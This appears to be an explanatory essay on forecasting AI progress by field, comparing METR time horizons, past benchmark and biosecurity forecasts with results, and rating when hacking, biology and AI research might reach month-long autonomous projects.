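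The profiles also suggest that abilities rise for different reasons. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, whereas training models to reason step by step clearly improved logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. However, the study used short written questions and its most advanced model was OpenAI's o1, so its results are weak evidence about month-long projects. The method also needs results from a model before it can predict that model's performance, so a forecaster would first have to guess a future model's profile.

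Comparing models with people also seems to require several numbers. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimates four abilities. In late August 2026, models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge, but on long practical tasks they were only reaching a skilled generalist's level. The estimates are rough because scores were available for only 6% of the possible pairs, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

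### A field's level and its speed

Human working time provides a fairer scale for comparing fields than test difficulty does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimates time horizons from existing benchmarks and driving records:

| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
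| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A field's level is its current horizon, meaning the length of the tasks models can complete in it, and its speed is how quickly that horizon grows. Computer use had a low level but a normal speed. If horizons double every four months, a field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than another's is 21 to 27 months behind. Driving had a low speed, which matters more in the long run. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold.

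Plentiful data evidently didn't guarantee fast progress for Tesla, which had one of the world's largest collections of driving data. Poor performance also doesn't necessarily indicate missing knowledge. In OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, 75% of the failures examined included inaccurate mouse clicks.

The estimates are rough because, for several benchmarks, METR knew only a model's overall score and had to assume how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR also expects all benchmarks to be easier than the corresponding real work, partly because developers can train models on anything a program can score.

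The gap in computer use closed quickly. The best score on OSWorld rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. People scored 72.4% when the benchmark's creators tested them. A forecaster who treated the low level in METR's comparison as a lasting weakness would have been wrong within months, at least for simple tasks. Physical work was still far behind. In January 2026, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee at about two minutes, though the model could do software tasks lasting hours.

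Software horizons have become hard to measure. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Later that year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

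### How good were past forecasts?

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI progress. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

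| Benchmark | Score at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were very accurate for AI research engineering and mathematics, but much too low for hacking. After reading the reasons some participants gave, Epoch AI suggests the hacking forecasts were low because some participants hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

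Expecting fast progress everywhere wouldn't have solved the problem. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff forecast Cybench particularly well, but each overestimated progress on either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

Extrapolating trends with a formula also had mixed results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted a RE-Bench score of 0.73 by January 2026, which was much further from the actual score than the survey's median was. For SWE-bench Verified, it predicted 54% or 87%, depending on how much effort developers put into getting the best performance from a model.

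The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance that model autonomy would rise from Low to Medium, and 60% for hacking, but only a 30% chance that biological and similar weapons would rise from Medium to High. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of these probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but forecasters clearly didn't expect biology to be the first field to reach High.

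Epoch AI attributes the error mainly to underestimating how much models could help non-experts. That may be only partly right. OpenAI gave the High rating as a precaution, so the forecasters may have judged the models' ability fairly well but misjudged how cautious the company would be.

Experts were more clearly wrong about written tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of practical laboratory problems. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The mistake matters because the median expert thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people from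 0.3% to 1.5%.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial with novices:

| Group | Success with the internet only | Success with AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
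| People with strong forecasting records | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for a beginner. However, there were only 17 of them.

The two mistakes make sense if forecasters thought of "AI for biology" as one capability, although answering written questions and doing laboratory work are very different tasks. Someone who had considered the data available for each task and how much error it tolerates might have predicted the difference, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

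### A forecast for three fields

Forecasts of the companies' danger ratings would mix up progress in each field with where the company set its thresholds. A better target is the same amount of human work in each field. Suppose a system receives only a goal, completes projects that would take an experienced professional about a month, and succeeds at least half the time:

- **Hacking:** it gets into a company's actively defended network, with the owner's permission.
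- **Biology:** it designs a harmless protein with a specified new property and confirms the result in an automated laboratory.
- **AI research:** it answers an open question well enough for experienced reviewers to accept the paper.

The general trend gives a starting date. A month is about 167 working hours, so going from a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 to one month takes 3.4 doublings. That points to mid-2027 if horizons double every four months, and to spring 2028 if they double every seven. But these dates are for self-contained software tasks with a clear measure of success. METR warns that month-long projects usually involve working with other people, which its tasks don't test.

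The forecaster next considers what makes each field easier or harder than such software tasks. The ratings below are subjective judgments on a scale from 1 (favours late arrival) to 5 (favours early arrival).

| Factor | Hacking | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant data | 4: plentiful code, fewer complete attacks | 2: few measured effects | 3: plentiful code, few records of judgement |
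| Transfer | 5: coding supplies much of the skill | 3: helps with planning more than with experiments | 4: helps with engineering, perhaps less with choosing questions |
| Speed and cost of checking | 5: often seconds | 1: often days or months | 3: minutes for code, months for large training runs |
| Tolerance for error | 3: attackers can retry, but defenders may notice | 2: one wrong step can ruin an experiment | 4: researchers can discard failed experiments |
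| Investment | 3: heavy for coding, but some developers avoid training on attacks | 3: a large market, but smaller AI projects | 5: central to developers' own plans |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 19 |

Hacking ranks only one point ahead of AI research, so their order could easily change. If small experiments turned out to predict the results of large training runs reliably, the checking rating for AI research might rise from 3 to 5, which would bring its total to 21 and put it first.

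Without the data rating, hacking and AI research score 16 each and biology scores 9, so in this forecast data abundance only breaks the tie between hacking and AI research. Biology comes last either way, and raising its checking rating from 1 to 5 would bring its total only to 15.

Adding the ratings assumes that a strength in one factor makes up for a weakness in another. If one severe weakness can hold back a whole field, it makes more sense to multiply them, which gives 900 for hacking, 720 for AI research and 36 for biology. The order is the same, but biology is much further behind. The factors also overlap, since investment pays for data and public code is one source of transfer, so neither method gives a precise result. As a rough judgment, the chance of reaching the target first might be 50% for hacking, 45% for AI research and 5% for biology.

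The totals don't translate directly into dates. For AI research, a forecaster could guess how much shorter the horizon is on open questions than on well-defined software tasks. If the horizon on open questions is ten times shorter and doubles every four months, the delay is about 13 months, which moves the early date from mid-2027 to summer 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies a much shorter delay. In biology, the horizon may also grow more slowly because experiments take time, so assuming a fixed delay would probably be too optimistic.

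A different biology task, giving novices written advice, could easily come first because it has plentiful data and tolerates some mistakes. It is also much closer than autonomous biological research to what OpenAI's High threshold covers. Biology can therefore require strong safeguards early even if autonomous research arrives last.

These ratings were also made with knowledge of events up to late 2026, so their fit with past events is no evidence for them. A forecaster should write down ratings and probabilities for several new tasks, then check them against the results. Comparing those forecasts with ones that use only the general trend would show whether the field ratings improve accuracy.

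### Which signs should change the forecast?

Some developments would change one of the ratings directly. The sizes of the changes are again judgments.

| Early sign | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A public dataset of measured biological effects that covers far more proteins than today's | Biology's data rating rises from 2 to 4 |
| Automated laboratories that run common experiments within a day for a few dollars each | Biology's checking rating rises from 1 to 3 |
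| Small training runs that reliably predict the results of large ones | AI research's checking rating rises from 3 to 5 |
| Reviewers accepting AI-written papers on unpublished questions | AI research's transfer rating rises from 4 to 5 |
| Developers removing security writing and attack exercises from training, followed by a stall in hacking ability | Hacking's data and transfer ratings each fall by 1 or 2 |

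The first two signs together would raise biology's score to 15, still below the other fields. They would matter more in a forecast that multiplies the ratings, raising biology's score sixfold, from 36 to 216.

We could learn about a different risk, people using AI to do laboratory work, by repeating the novice trial. After seeing the first results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI models to succeed in a 2026 repeat. If 25% succeeded, compared with 5% of those with only the internet, the median forecaster would raise the estimated risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

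Other signs would change how much weight a forecaster should give data in every field. If models with no relevant training did as well on a new and unusual test as their general ability predicted, that would support the "deep" view and make field-by-field counts less useful. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what developers have included in training.

A forecaster who sees a sudden rise in the general index should look for confirmation, such as faster progress on tests outside the index, before bringing every date forward. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration.
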